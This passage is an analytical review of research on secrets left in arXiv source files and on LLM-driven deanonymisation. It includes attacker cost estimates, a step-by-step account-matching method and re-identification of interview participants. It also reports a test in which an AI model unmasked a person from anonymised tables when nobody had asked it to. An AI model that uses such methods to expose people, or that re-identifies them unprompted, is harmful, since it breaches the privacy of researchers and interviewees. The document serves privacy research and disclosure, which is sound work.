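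A pattern-based search found far fewer passwords. Pennekamp and colleagues ran regular expressions over all 2.7 million submissions with source files, checked the matches by hand, and confirmed passwords in 82 submissions. At the rate Dubniczky and colleagues report, there should have been about 1,400. The use of an LLM is not the only reason for the difference. Pennekamp and colleagues also applied an entropy filter with a cutoff of 3, which would have excluded many short passwords. The two teams may also have defined a real password differently.

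### What it cost

Running the LLM cost $50.40 and took a little over five hours. The download cost another $37, bringing the total to less than $90, or under a tenth of a cent per submission. In calculating the LLM cost, Dubniczky and colleagues put the comments at 224 million tokens. Reading that much text costs $15.68 at Qwen's price, and the instructions to the model and its answers account for the rest of the $50.40.

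A rough estimate shows what human readers would have cost. 224 million tokens are about 168 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 11,200 hours, more than five years of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the job would cost $168,000, over 3,000 times as much as the LLM. (This is generous to the human readers, who would have to stay alert through millions of remarks about commas.)

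For someone who wants only passwords, the condition p × v > c is much easier to meet with an LLM. If human readers had found the same 47 credentials, each would have cost about $3,600, so almost nobody would have looked for them. With the LLM, each cost less than $2, including the download but not the time to check it, so even a stolen login of little value would cover the cost.

The researchers changed their minds about whether criminals could afford to search all of arXiv. In the first version of the paper, they put the cost at about $25,000, "prohibitively expensive for most potential actors". In the revised version they estimate about $3,300, so the conference abstract by Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2026) describes the search as "economically viable for low-resource adversaries". They now attribute the $25,000 figure to a more expensive model, GPT-5-mini. That figure looks too high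 even for GPT-5-mini, because they calculated it at $1.25 per million tokens, the price they list for the full GPT-5. At the $0.25 they list for the mini version, the LLM's share of the cost would be about $5,000.

The estimate of $3,300 is also too high. To get the LLM's share, Dubniczky and colleagues multiply $50.40 by 30, because arXiv is about 30 times as large as their sample, and then by 0.816, the proportion of papers with usable comments. The result is $1,234, but they give it as roughly $2,200. They also should not have multiplied by 0.816, since the $50.40 already covers only papers with usable comments. The correct calculation is

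30 × $50.40 + 30 × $37 = $1,512 + $1,110 ≈ $2,600.

These prices date from October 2025. At the time, Llama 3.3 70B, another open-weight model, cost little more than half as much as Qwen and found 49 of the benchmark's 50 credentials. Open-weight models have improved considerably since, so a searcher today can probably get a better model for similar money. Even at ten times the price, using the LLM to read the sample would have cost $504, or 0.3% of the estimate for human readers.

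### How reliable the counts are

Dubniczky and colleagues checked every credential and network identifier by hand, but only about 10% of the finds in each of the three large classes. They do not report how many of those were correct. For PII alone, 10% is about 700 papers, which is enough to estimate precision to within four percentage points if the selection was random. The researchers could probably have calculated precision, the most useful number missing from the study, from their own notes.

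The benchmark's error rate cannot have applied to individual comments in the real collection. Of the benchmark's 300 snippets, 256 contained no PII, and Qwen wrongly flagged 11 of those, or 4.3%. At that rate, the 6.6 million comments would have produced more than 280,000 false alarms for PII alone. The whole search produced only 13,806 detections, about 0.2% of the number of comments.

One possible reason is that the LLM read many comments at once. The cost of the run suggests this, since it was $50.40 in total, and sending just 200 tokens of instructions with each of the 6.6 million comments would have cost more than $90. If the LLM judged all of a paper's comments together and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the roughly 82,000 papers with usable comments, it would have produced about 3,500 false alarms, half of all the papers it flagged for PII. If it judged smaller batches, its error rate must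 have been lower than on the benchmark, but by an unknown amount. Precision for PII might be 50% or 95%.

Recall is just as uncertain, because the researchers do not report reading any of the comments that the LLM did not flag. Qwen found every credential and every piece of PII in the benchmark, but the snippets were created for that test and two thirds of them contained something sensitive, whereas real secrets are rarer and messier. Dubniczky and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles encoded or fragmented secrets badly and probably undercounts some kinds of exposure.

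An independent test with the same model gave very different results. Pennekamp and colleagues had Qwen-2.5 72B classify about 114 million comments from arXiv, and it flagged 7.0% as potentially private or sensitive. They labelled 500 comments by hand to check the model, found an F1 of 0.71, and estimated that at least 3.6% of all comments really were sensitive. At that rate, the 6.6 million comments in the smaller study would include almost 240,000 sensitive ones.

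Some of this gap arises because Dubniczky and colleagues count a paper only once per class. Much of the rest probably comes from what the model was asked to find. Pennekamp and colleagues included opinions about other researchers' work and ordinary discussions between authors, which a stricter reader would leave out. The share of "sensitive" comments on arXiv therefore depends on a definition that people disagree about, and a better model alone would not settle it.

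The conflict class is supposed to exclude disputes with reviewers, but about 78% of its 3,283 papers are also in the peer-review class. Only 714 are in the conflict class but not the peer-review class. This much overlap suggests that the LLM often labelled complaints about reviewers as disputes between authors, although some overlap is natural because authors do disagree among themselves about how to answer reviewers. Dubniczky and colleagues also say in their summary that the class includes admissions of false results, but the definition they gave the models mentions only disagreements, so 3,283 is not a count of such admissions.

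Even the counts for credentials, the most thoroughly checked class, are inconsistent. The detailed breakdown lists papers by combination of classes, and the combinations that include credentials total 58 papers, but the summary gives 47. The conflict class is off by 11 in the other direction, with 3,272 papers in the breakdown and 3,283 in the summary. The overall total is 13,806 in both, so 11 papers seem to have changed class in one count but not in the other. Perhaps a manual check found no real credentials in them, though it is odd that all 11 then turned out to be disputes.

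It is also unclear how many of the logins still worked. Dubniczky and colleagues describe their rule as "passive verification", so they presumably judged the credentials by reading them, without trying to log in. A password for a conference's submission page may be useless once the conference is over. The study reaches the hundreds of exposed credentials mentioned in its abstract only by counting links and access tokens along with the passwords.

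Dubniczky and colleagues say they drew the sample uniformly at random, but they must have taken whole archives rather than individual papers. They needed only 808 archives, just enough to hold the sample, whereas 100,000 papers chosen one by one would have been scattered over almost all of arXiv's archives. If papers in the same archive resemble each other, for example because their authors uploaded them in the same month, the sample contains less information than 100,000 independent choices would. This probably makes little difference to the common classes, but it could matter more for the 47 credentials, where a few unusual archives would shift the rate noticeably.

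### Whether every find is a leak

Some readers objected that the study inflates its results by counting information that nobody needs to hide. The coordinates in a photo of laboratory equipment usually lead to a university building whose address is on the university's website. Organisations also publish their postal addresses and bank account numbers so that people can write to them and pay them.

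In the revised version, Dubniczky and colleagues reply that the context of a disclosure matters, especially whether the author intended it. Text in a comment or an unused file does not appear in the PDF, so the author presumably didn't mean for the public to see it. They add that a harmless detail can help a fraudster who combines it with a name and an employer.

This is close to Nissenbaum's theory. It justifies listing such finds but does not show that they are dangerous. The researchers rate bank account numbers and postal addresses as low in severity, but photo coordinates as high, above disputes between co-authors. They do not separate photos taken at someone's home from those taken at work, and the locations of most of the 631 photos may not be secret.

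The objection doesn't affect the main figure, because the LLM flagged the 9,926 papers based on their comments, and the photos and bank account numbers are counted separately. But a similar objection does affect it. PII accounts for half of the 13,806 detections, and its definition includes names and email addresses, which most scientific papers list for their authors on the first page. A commented-out author list could count as a privacy breach even if it repeated the title page word for word, and the argument about intent would not help, since the authors had published the same details on purpose. The study does not indicate how often this happened. Excluding papers flagged only for PII would reduce the total from 9,926 to 4,237, or about 4% of the sample.

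## A census of hidden content in 2.7 million arXiv submissions

In *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Pennekamp and colleagues examined all 2.7 million submissions with source files from arXiv's launch in 1991 to the end of 2025, or 93% of all papers on the site. A sample of 100,000 submissions gives a fair idea of how often co-authors' private notes end up online, but it contains very few passwords. The researchers collected several versions of 1.1 million papers and counted a problem if it occurred in any version, since old source files stay online.

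The researchers found that 88% of submissions contained material that does not affect the PDF and that their authors had probably added themselves. Most of this material is probably harmless, and the figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted.

### Files, metadata and text

Pennekamp and colleagues searched at three levels, starting with whole files. A LaTeX paper has a main file that loads other files, which may load more. The researchers traced which files were loaded, starting from the main file, and classed the rest, such as old drafts and discarded figures, as unused.

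In an independent study, *X-raying the arXiv*, Apruzzese and Fass (2026) analysed about 600,000 submissions from the first four months of each year from 2015 to 2025 and found that 27% of the data, by size, was unnecessary. The census figure is similar, at 23% for the 2.32 million papers that still compile with current software.

The next level was metadata. A program called ExifTool extracted the coordinates, user names, software versions and other details that cameras and editing software had stored in images, PDFs and other files.

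The last level was text that never reaches the PDF, most commonly comments after a percent sign. Co-authors may also define a command, such as `\note{...}`, that prints their remarks in red while they are drafting, then redefine it to print nothing before they submit. The remarks disappear from the PDF but stay in the source file. LaTeX also ignores anything after `\end{document}` and any passage that an author has switched off with a conditional.

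The researchers found the hidden content with a parser, which works out the structure of a document instead of matching strings. About 9% of the comments it found were text that a command had discarded. Dubniczky and colleagues would have missed these because they counted only lines with percent signs and marked comment blocks. In 681,000 submissions, the parser skipped passages it couldn't read, about 10 kilobytes per submission on average, so the true amount of hidden text is probably somewhat higher.

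### The uniqueness filter

The first count came to 12 million unused files, 144 million pieces of metadata and 644 million comments. Many of these came from journal and conference LaTeX templates, which are full of instructions and spare files, rather than from the authors.

Pennekamp and colleagues therefore kept only "interesting" content, defined as anything found in at most two submissions. They allowed two because authors sometimes reuse their own material and short comments can match by chance. The filter reduced the number of comments from 644 million to 114 million, and the share of submissions with at least one comment from 95% to 75%.

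After filtering, 56% of submissions still had their own metadata and 25% had their own unused files. In total, 88% had at least one of the three kinds of hidden content, and 18% had all three.

The filter is a sensible way to separate authors' material from templates, but it does not measure sensitivity. A crossed-out equation is usually unique but of no interest to anyone. The filter would also miss an internal note that a laboratory had pasted into three papers.

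Hidden content has slowly become more common, especially since 2017. Mathematics and physics papers have fewer unused files than papers in other fields, perhaps because they have fewer files in total.

### What turned up

The researchers searched all the text files for specific kinds of sensitive content, using a large public collection of regular expressions, and checked samples of the matches by hand. They also opened some of the links to see whether strangers could access the content. The table combines these results with findings from the metadata and the unused files.

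| Find | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions with GPS locations | 7,326 |
| Google Docs links that let anyone read the document | 1,119 |
| Google Docs links that let anyone edit it | 699 |
| Cases of access to survey participants' data | 18 |
| API tokens | 265, in 128 submissions |
| Passwords | 171, in 82 submissions |
| Private cryptographic keys | 4, in 4 submissions |
| Complete Git repositories, with their editing history | 74 submissions |

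Apruzzese and Fass opened all 314 Google Docs links they found in comments from the first four months of 2025. Of these, 200 led to documents that anyone could read and that contained confidential data, including peer reviews, cover letters, minutes of meetings, student assignments and a shift schedule. The total number of sensitive Google documents is probably much higher, because this count leaves out the previous three decades of submissions.

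The GPS figure agrees better with earlier work. It amounts to about 270 submissions per 100,000, and Dubniczky and colleagues found 631 photos with coordinates in their 100,000. The two results match if an affected paper has two or three such photos.

A single location is often just a university building, but 2,238 submissions contained several locations. In 235 of these, the locations were between 300 metres and 50 kilometres apart, a plausible daily commute. Pennekamp and colleagues looked at ten of the 235, and nine included both research buildings and residential areas. Someone who combined the photos might therefore learn where a researcher lives.

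An unused template from another conference can also suggest that a paper was rejected there before it appeared elsewhere. In a small and unrepresentative sample of 115 papers with an unused template from USENIX, a computing association that runs several conferences, 77% had appeared somewhere that does not use USENIX templates. This does not prove that USENIX reviewers rejected them, since the authors may have copied the file from an older project.

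The researchers found 269 submissions that use LaTeX packages to black out text. The black bar covers the words in the PDF, but the source file still contains them.

### Sorting 114 million comments

Regular expressions can't distinguish a cut paragraph from a complaint about a colleague, so the researchers gave the unique comments to an LLM. They used Qwen2.5-72B, the open-weight model Dubniczky and colleagues also used, but ran it on their own machines so that no outside company would see the comments. A thief could also run the model locally to avoid being seen by an outside company. The work took 580 hours on two graphics cards. It would have cost about $870 at the price per comment that the smaller study paid an outside provider.

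The model sorted the comments into six classes:

| Class | Share of comments | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Academic text, such as cut paragraphs | 44% | 76% |
| LaTeX markup, such as disabled tables | 30% | 92% |
| Notes on the bibliography | 9.1% | 62% |
| Conversation between co-authors | 7.9% | 72% |
| Formatting aids, such as dividing lines | 1.7% | 64% |
| To-do items | 1.0% | 44% |

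The last column must refer to submissions that have unique comments, because only 75% of all submissions have any.

Pennekamp and colleagues tested the model on 500 comments they had labelled by hand. Its F1 score for the six classes was 0.83, averaged with equal weight for each class, but only 0.71 for flagging comments that might be sensitive.

The model flagged 7.0% of comments, or about 8 million. After allowing for wrong flags, the researchers put the minimum at 3.6%, or about 4 million. They calculated this minimum by resampling their labelled comments at random 10,000 times to see how much the result depended on chance. If the true share is that low, at most about half of the model's flags were right.

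Even correctly flagged comments are rarely dangerous. The researchers also tested the 13,241 comments in their own 51 arXiv papers. The model flagged 6.4% as private, nearly the same share as for arXiv as a whole, but the researchers found no major problem among them.

Other comments could hurt an author's reputation even though they are useless to a thief. For example, some to-do items mention methodological weaknesses that were left out of the published paper.

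### Why 88% and 9.9% do not conflict

The 88% figure and the 9.9% of their sample that Dubniczky and colleagues flagged measure different things. A paper with only a crossed-out equation and a harmless leftover figure counts toward the 88%, but the 9.9% includes only papers whose comments an LLM judged to contain something sensitive, such as a phone number or a dispute between co-authors.

Apruzzese and Fass provide a useful figure in between, because they had people do the judging. Two researchers independently read all the comments and unused files of 200 randomly chosen submissions from 2025, then discussed their verdicts until they agreed. They considered 40 of the 200, or 20%, problematic:

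- 16 contained exchanges between authors;
- 6 leaked data, such as unpublished results or confidential documents;
- 6 contained foreign-language text whose machine translation almost exactly matched the paper;
- 1 contained offensive language;
- 11 had other problems, such as acknowledgements missing from the PDF.

The translations and most of the "other" problems would not have fit any class in the smaller LLM study. Without them, 23 papers remain, or 11.5%, which is close to that study's 9.9%. The match is partly luck, because 200 papers is a small sample. Also, half of the LLM's detections were personal data, which the human readers counted only if it wasn't public elsewhere. Still, the match suggests that roughly one paper in ten contains something a careful reader would call a leak.

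The human readers disagree much more with the census. They found problematic exchanges between authors in 8% of papers, while the census model found conversation in 72%. Some of the difference comes from harmless conversation, which the human readers ignored. Errors probably explain another part, because they accumulate when a paper has many comments. Suppose the model wrongly labels 1% of other comments as conversation. For a paper with 50 comments and no conversation, the chance of at least one wrong label is

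1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

A model can therefore be right about nearly every comment and still wrong about a large share of papers. Anyone using these results against a particular author would have to read the comments first.

### Passwords found by pattern and by LLM

The smaller study used an LLM and found passwords in 47 of 100,000 submissions. The census used patterns and found them in 82 of 2.7 million, or about three per 100,000. The smaller study's rate is about 15 times as high, but the two numbers measure different things, so the gap is not strong evidence that the LLM is better at finding passwords.

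The figure of 82 is itself doubtful. In their main text, Pennekamp and colleagues report 171 "generic passwords" in 82 submissions after checking by hand. In the appendix, the same two numbers describe passwords inside web addresses, and the researchers estimate that only 52 to 73 of the 171 are real. Generic passwords have a separate entry, with about 2,500 matches in 735 submissions, of which an estimated 456 to 632 are real. The main text probably took its numbers from the wrong line. (The 265 API tokens do fit the appendix, where the confirmed keys add up to roughly the same total.)

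If the appendix is right, the LLM's advantage shrinks. At most about 632 submissions can contain a real generic password, or 23 per 100,000, and the LLM's rate is twice that. If the real passwords are spread evenly over the matches, about 160 submissions contain one, and the LLM's rate is eight times that of the pattern matches.

The searches also differed in other ways:

- The patterns covered all text files and often several versions of a paper. The LLM read only the comments, in one version. This should have favoured the patterns.
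- The entropy filter in the census favoured the LLM, because it threw out many short passwords.
- Neither team tried to log in, so each relied on its own judgment of what a real password looks like.

Such differences can evidently matter a lot even when two teams use the same kind of tool. Both teams searched for bank account numbers with patterns, not an LLM. Dubniczky and colleagues report 92 in 100,000 submissions, while the census estimate is 21 to 45 in all 2.7 million. The smaller study's rate is more than 50 times as high, a bigger gap than the one for passwords.

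A better comparison would run both methods on the same papers and count how many of the 47 logins the patterns also find, but neither team reports one. The closest to a controlled test is still the benchmark on which TruffleHog found four of 50 credentials and the better LLMs found all 50. The LLM almost certainly finds more passwords in prose, but "15 times" is not a reliable estimate of how many more.

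The gap is wider for remarks about peer review. The census found words such as "reviewer" and "rebuttal" in the comments of about 3,200 of 2.7 million submissions. The LLM in the smaller study flagged 3,386 out of 100,000, a rate 28 times as high. This comparison has the same weaknesses, and the search terms may have been narrower than the description suggests. Still, a large gap would be expected for disclosures that depend on context.

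### Security researchers leak more

Pennekamp and colleagues found more hidden content in computer science papers than in papers from other fields, and still more in security papers, although security researchers should know better than most what a source file can reveal. Papers from the highest-ranked security conferences had more than those from the next rank down. All of these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001) and remained when the team adjusted for the length of the LaTeX files.

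Of 1,974 security papers that the researchers matched to a conference, only 243 had no unused files or hidden text. Of those, 70 (3.5% of the 1,974) also had no metadata.

With so many papers, however, even a small difference is statistically significant, and the researchers describe the differences between fields and venues as minor. The result also depends on the measure, since security papers did not stand out when Apruzzese and Fass compared fields by the size of unused files. The most likely explanation for the difference is that security researchers have more complicated projects, with more code, data and figures, and are no more careful than anyone else about cleaning up. They may know about the risk in general and still forget that their source files are public.

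### Telling arXiv and the authors

Between August and December 2025, three teams of researchers wrote to arXiv about the problem. Pennekamp and colleagues first reported a bug that left some papers' source files available to anyone who knew the address, even though arXiv had removed the links to them. arXiv fixed the bug promptly.

The researchers then asked for the email addresses of authors whose papers contained passwords, keys or open documents. arXiv refused, saying it protected authors' identities even from trusted researchers. When they asked arXiv to forward the warnings itself, they got no answer. Apruzzese and Fass also suggested that arXiv write to authors, and in January 2026 it replied that it had no intention of contacting them en masse. arXiv holds that authors are primarily responsible for what they upload.

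In November 2025, Pennekamp and colleagues therefore collected addresses from the papers themselves and sent a survey link to 2,660 authors of 1,141 papers. Of those contacted, 112 (about 4%) completed the survey. The researchers report a response rate of 5.3%, perhaps because some messages never arrived.

Only 41% of the respondents said they already knew that the source files were available and what that implied. 43% agreed that the information was sensitive, while 21% said that their files contained nothing sensitive. The second group had 74% fewer unused files and 36% fewer unique comments, so authors seem to have some sense of what they have exposed.

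These percentages don't describe arXiv authors in general. The researchers had written only to people whose papers contained open documents or credentials, and had just warned them that their files might leak sensitive information. People who didn't care had little reason to reply. Behaviour may be better evidence. Of the nine authors who replied that their open documents were not sensitive, seven restricted access anyway.

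By March 2026, authors had updated 18 of the 1,141 papers. Apruzzese and Fass had more success with a smaller campaign. Starting in August 2025, they sent 161 emails, and authors had updated 36 submissions by October. Of the 35 people who replied, 27 said they had not meant to publish all their source files, and only two wanted everything to stay as it was.

One reason for the difference may be that Apruzzese and Fass told authors that a new upload would overwrite the old source files. Pennekamp and colleagues say the old files remain accessible, and their evidence is better because they downloaded several versions of more than a million papers. Copies also exist outside arXiv, for example at the Internet Archive. An author who only uploads a clean version may therefore have a false sense of security. The effective remedy is to change the password or close the shared document.

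It is unclear whether anyone with bad intentions has searched these files. In May 2025, Pennekamp and colleagues submitted a paper with decoy web addresses, some visible in the PDF and others only in the source files. By the time they published, visitors had opened only the visible ones. This is weak evidence that nobody is searching the source files, because it comes from a single paper and a thief who collected passwords without opening links would leave no trace.

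### Why the analysis code is private

Pennekamp and colleagues published their aggregate results with disguised paper numbers and a tool that authors can use to clean their files. They withheld the code that finds the secrets because others could use it to repeat the search and exploit any secrets they found. By contrast, Dubniczky and colleagues released their tools, including the instructions they gave the model.

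Withholding the code probably offers little protection now. The other team's tools are public, both teams used the same public collection of patterns, and anyone can download the model. Pennekamp and colleagues' cleaning tool, whose code is public, also reuses the method for finding the less common kinds of hidden text. But without the census's code or the real paper numbers, outsiders can't easily check whether it found passwords in 82 submissions or in several hundred.

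## Linking pseudonymous posts and interviews to real people

Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person, often by combining small details from many posts. LLMs can now do this for a few dollars per account, at least when the person has written a lot and has a public profile elsewhere.

### From film ratings to forum posts

In the best-known early attack, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to match film ratings that Netflix had published without customers' names to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Their method compares which films two people have rated, how they rated them and when. Films with few ratings count for more, because thousands of people have rated any popular film. In Lermen and colleagues' version of the method, a film with ten ratings counts almost five times as much as one with 100,000.

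Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated this attack with LLM agents. They gave the agents a few of one customer's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates, and had them pick out that customer from 1,000 Netflix customers. With two films, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right customer 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight films, all of them were right at least 97% of the time.

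LLMs are only somewhat better than the older method on structured data. The older method was limited mainly because it needed a table of films, scores and dates, whereas forum posts are free text.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that LLMs could infer personal details from the posts themselves. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this unusual turn. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled up to eight attributes for each, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. It still got 55% of locations right after a commercial tool had removed every explicit mention of a place.

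The 85.5% figure covers only the attributes that the labellers were reasonably sure of, about two per profile, so it is not the chance that an LLM can work out a given fact about a given user. The test also did not include naming anyone.

### Naming Hacker News users

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify people by name, rather than only infer their attributes. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarised each user's posts and removed names, web links and user names. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary.

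The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each wrong answer could attribute a stranger's opinions to someone who never expressed them.

Each search cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work.

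Two smaller tests on Reddit gave weaker results. The agent correctly named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic communities and misidentified five. Among 36 people who had asked for CV advice in a forum for software engineers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Many of these people had written only about software in general, without mentioning an employer or a project.

### Matching accounts in bulk

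An agent that searches the web is hard to study, because nobody outside the search company knows how the search engine ranks its results. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second method that matches profiles within a fixed collection. It has four steps:

1. An LLM reads each account's posts and extracts clues to identity, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
2. A program converts the clues into an embedding and finds the accounts with the most similar embeddings.
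3. An LLM compares the closest candidates, 15 or 100 depending on the test, and picks the likeliest. In two of the three tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. The method ranks the matches by confidence, and the searcher discards those below a chosen level.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Teaches chemistry in Leeds, keeps bees" and "Yorkshire science teacher with two hives" have hardly a word in common, but their embeddings should be close. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

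similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

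This arithmetic takes very little compute, and it eliminates most of the text the LLM would otherwise have to process. Without it, comparing every profile with every account in the largest collection would have taken about 88 million LLM judgments.

The researchers tested the method in three ways. First, they looked for the Hacker News accounts of the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. Second, for Reddit users who discussed films in several communities, they tried to match each user's posts in the largest community to their posts in the others, using only their opinions of films. Third, they split Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart and tried to match the parts.

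The table shows recall when the searcher sets the confidence level so that 90% or 99% of the proposed matches are correct. The older method is adapted from the Netflix attack.

| Test | Profiles to match | Candidates | LLM method, 90% precision | LLM method, 99% precision | Older method, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
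| Film discussions on Reddit | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit histories cut in two | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the best result is 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with near 0% for the best older method. The 68% seems to come from the LinkedIn test with the pool cut to 1,000 candidates. The 45.1% figure is also uncertain, because another passage gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test.

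The older method did so badly partly because it used so little information. For the divided histories, it used only the Reddit communities a person had posted in. For the LinkedIn test, it used a list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages and cities, which an LLM had to extract from the Hacker News posts. The comparison shows how much is gained by reading everything a person wrote, but not that every method without an LLM would fail, since the researchers tried only this one.

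In the film test, success depended heavily on how much a person had posted. At 90% precision, the method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The divided-history test included only heavy users, with at least 100 comments in each half.

### Larger pools and missing matches

A larger pool makes matching harder because more people resemble the target. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

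recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Every tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the rate by about nine percentage points. For a million candidates, the formula predicts 45%, compared with an estimated 35% for the divided Reddit histories. Both figures are extrapolated well beyond the measured range, but the decline is slow enough that being one of many users on a large site offers little protection.

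A bigger problem for the searcher is that most accounts may have no match in the pool at all. In the three tests above, every profile had one. In general,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

where π is the share of profiles that have a match, TPR is recall, FMR is the share of matchable profiles for which the method picks the wrong account, and FPIR is the share of unmatchable profiles for which it picks anyone at all.

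Suppose that recall is 50% and the method wrongly matches 3% of profiles, whether or not they have a true match. If all 10,000 profiles have one, the method makes 5,000 correct matches and 300 wrong ones, a precision of 94%. If only 100 have one, it makes 50 correct matches and 300 wrong ones, and precision falls to 14%. The searcher can raise precision by accepting only the most confident matches, but then finds fewer people.

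Lermen and colleagues report that recall stays at about 9%, with 90% precision, even if only one profile in 10,000 has a match. They tested too few profiles to support this. That precision requires the method to wrongly name someone for no more than about one in a million profiles without a match, and the researchers tested 5,000 such profiles. They must have seen no false alarms at the confidence level used for this estimate, but zero in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of three in 5,000. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the names would be correct.

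### Writing style

While these methods mostly use what people say, stylometry uses features of their style, such as sentence length and vocabulary range. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, gave GPT-4.1 a dozen such measurements and asked it who had written various news articles.

The agent did best, with an F1 of 0.827, when it had a single suspect and 500 of that person's earlier articles. Half of the test articles were by the suspect, so attributing every article to the suspect would have scored 0.67, if F1 has its usual meaning here. The agent did clearly better than that but was far from reliable. With ten suspects, its F1 fell to 0.363.

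Without a suspect, the agent had to find candidates on the web, and it never named the right author. When the researchers gave it a prepared database of journalists and their articles, its first guess was right 7.8% of the time.

This limits what one can conclude about anonymous writing in general. An author who reveals nothing about their life is still hard to find by style alone, although forum posts may be more distinctive than news articles, because editing makes the style of articles more uniform. The single-suspect result matters more to someone like an employee whose manager already wonders who wrote an anonymous article.

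### How easy the test subjects were to find

Researchers can only score a guess about someone's identity if they know the right answer, so Lermen and colleagues used people who had revealed who they were. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to stay anonymous and has probably written freely about their job. The researchers removed each person's name and links but kept employers, universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues, which a careful person might never mention. They say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

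The split Reddit histories avoid this problem because those users did not have to reveal who they were. But both halves of each history come from one account, and someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness or an employer may write about quite different things there. Matching two pseudonyms also doesn't reveal the person's real name.

Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for real targets, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, so a guess is likely to be correct in any setting. However, if recall falls and the rate of wrong guesses doesn't, a larger share of the guesses will be wrong. If the agent searched for 338 more cautious people, named 23 correctly and still made 25 mistakes, its precision would be 48% instead of 90%.

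Lower recall also raises the cost of each correct identification. If an agent could identify only 5% of ordinary pseudonymous accounts, each correct name would cost $20 to $80. That would make many kinds of mass fraud too expensive, but not a stalker's search for the owner of one account. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop (*LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, 2026) that people who relied for their safety on nobody spending hours or days investigating them have lost that protection. Paleka and colleagues later showed that an agent can compile a dossier on someone once the searcher has their name.

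### Published interviews

A set of real interviews provides better evidence about people who had not revealed their identities. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used an LLM with web search to look for publications that matched the projects scientists had described in detail in their interviews. Li tried this on the 24 interviews that seemed to mention published work and found the publication for six, at less than $0.50 and about four minutes per interview. Some were dissertations, which have only one author, while a paper with several authors narrows the search to a small group. Li contacted the company the day after it released the interviews.

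Some interviewees had doubted their own technical skills or criticised their colleagues. The interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nobody would attribute their answers to them. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to have the raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on interviews with 33 of the scientists. It named 11, but the researchers found that two of the interviews contradicted the named person's career. The remaining nine are 27% of the interviews they tried and 7% of all the scientists. Ko and colleagues, working independently, identified six.

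Two later studies searched all 1,250 interviews. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) found 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counted 53, but that total includes cases in which the search led only to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

None of these researchers had a list of the real participants, so every count depends on their judgment. Wen and Li repeated their searches and generally kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. This removes random errors, but not mistakes that the model repeats in every run.

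Other kinds of text may reveal less. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations that they had selected as relevant to privacy, and it identified one person, a member of their own research group. They also gave it 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had published in 2006, chosen for their repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. From these, the agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public records.

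An agent may identify someone even when nobody has asked it to. In another test by Ko and colleagues, a user asked for a routine analysis of two small tables, one of them anonymised. One person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%.

### 822 simulated interviews

Wen and Li, of Northeastern University, had an LLM write simulated interviews with people whose identities were known. They used 822 people who had introduced themselves in a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives or work. For each person, the LLM read web pages the person had linked to, then wrote an interview in the style of Anthropic's interviews, without direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell the simulated interviews from real ones.

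The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and blocked search results from the original forum. The five best combinations each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

An answer counted as correct if any of the names a model proposed was right, and one model proposed 2,087 candidates for the 822 interviews. But the models' confidence ratings were usually a good guide to which guesses were correct. For six combinations, 89% to 97% of the names the models marked as high-confidence were correct.

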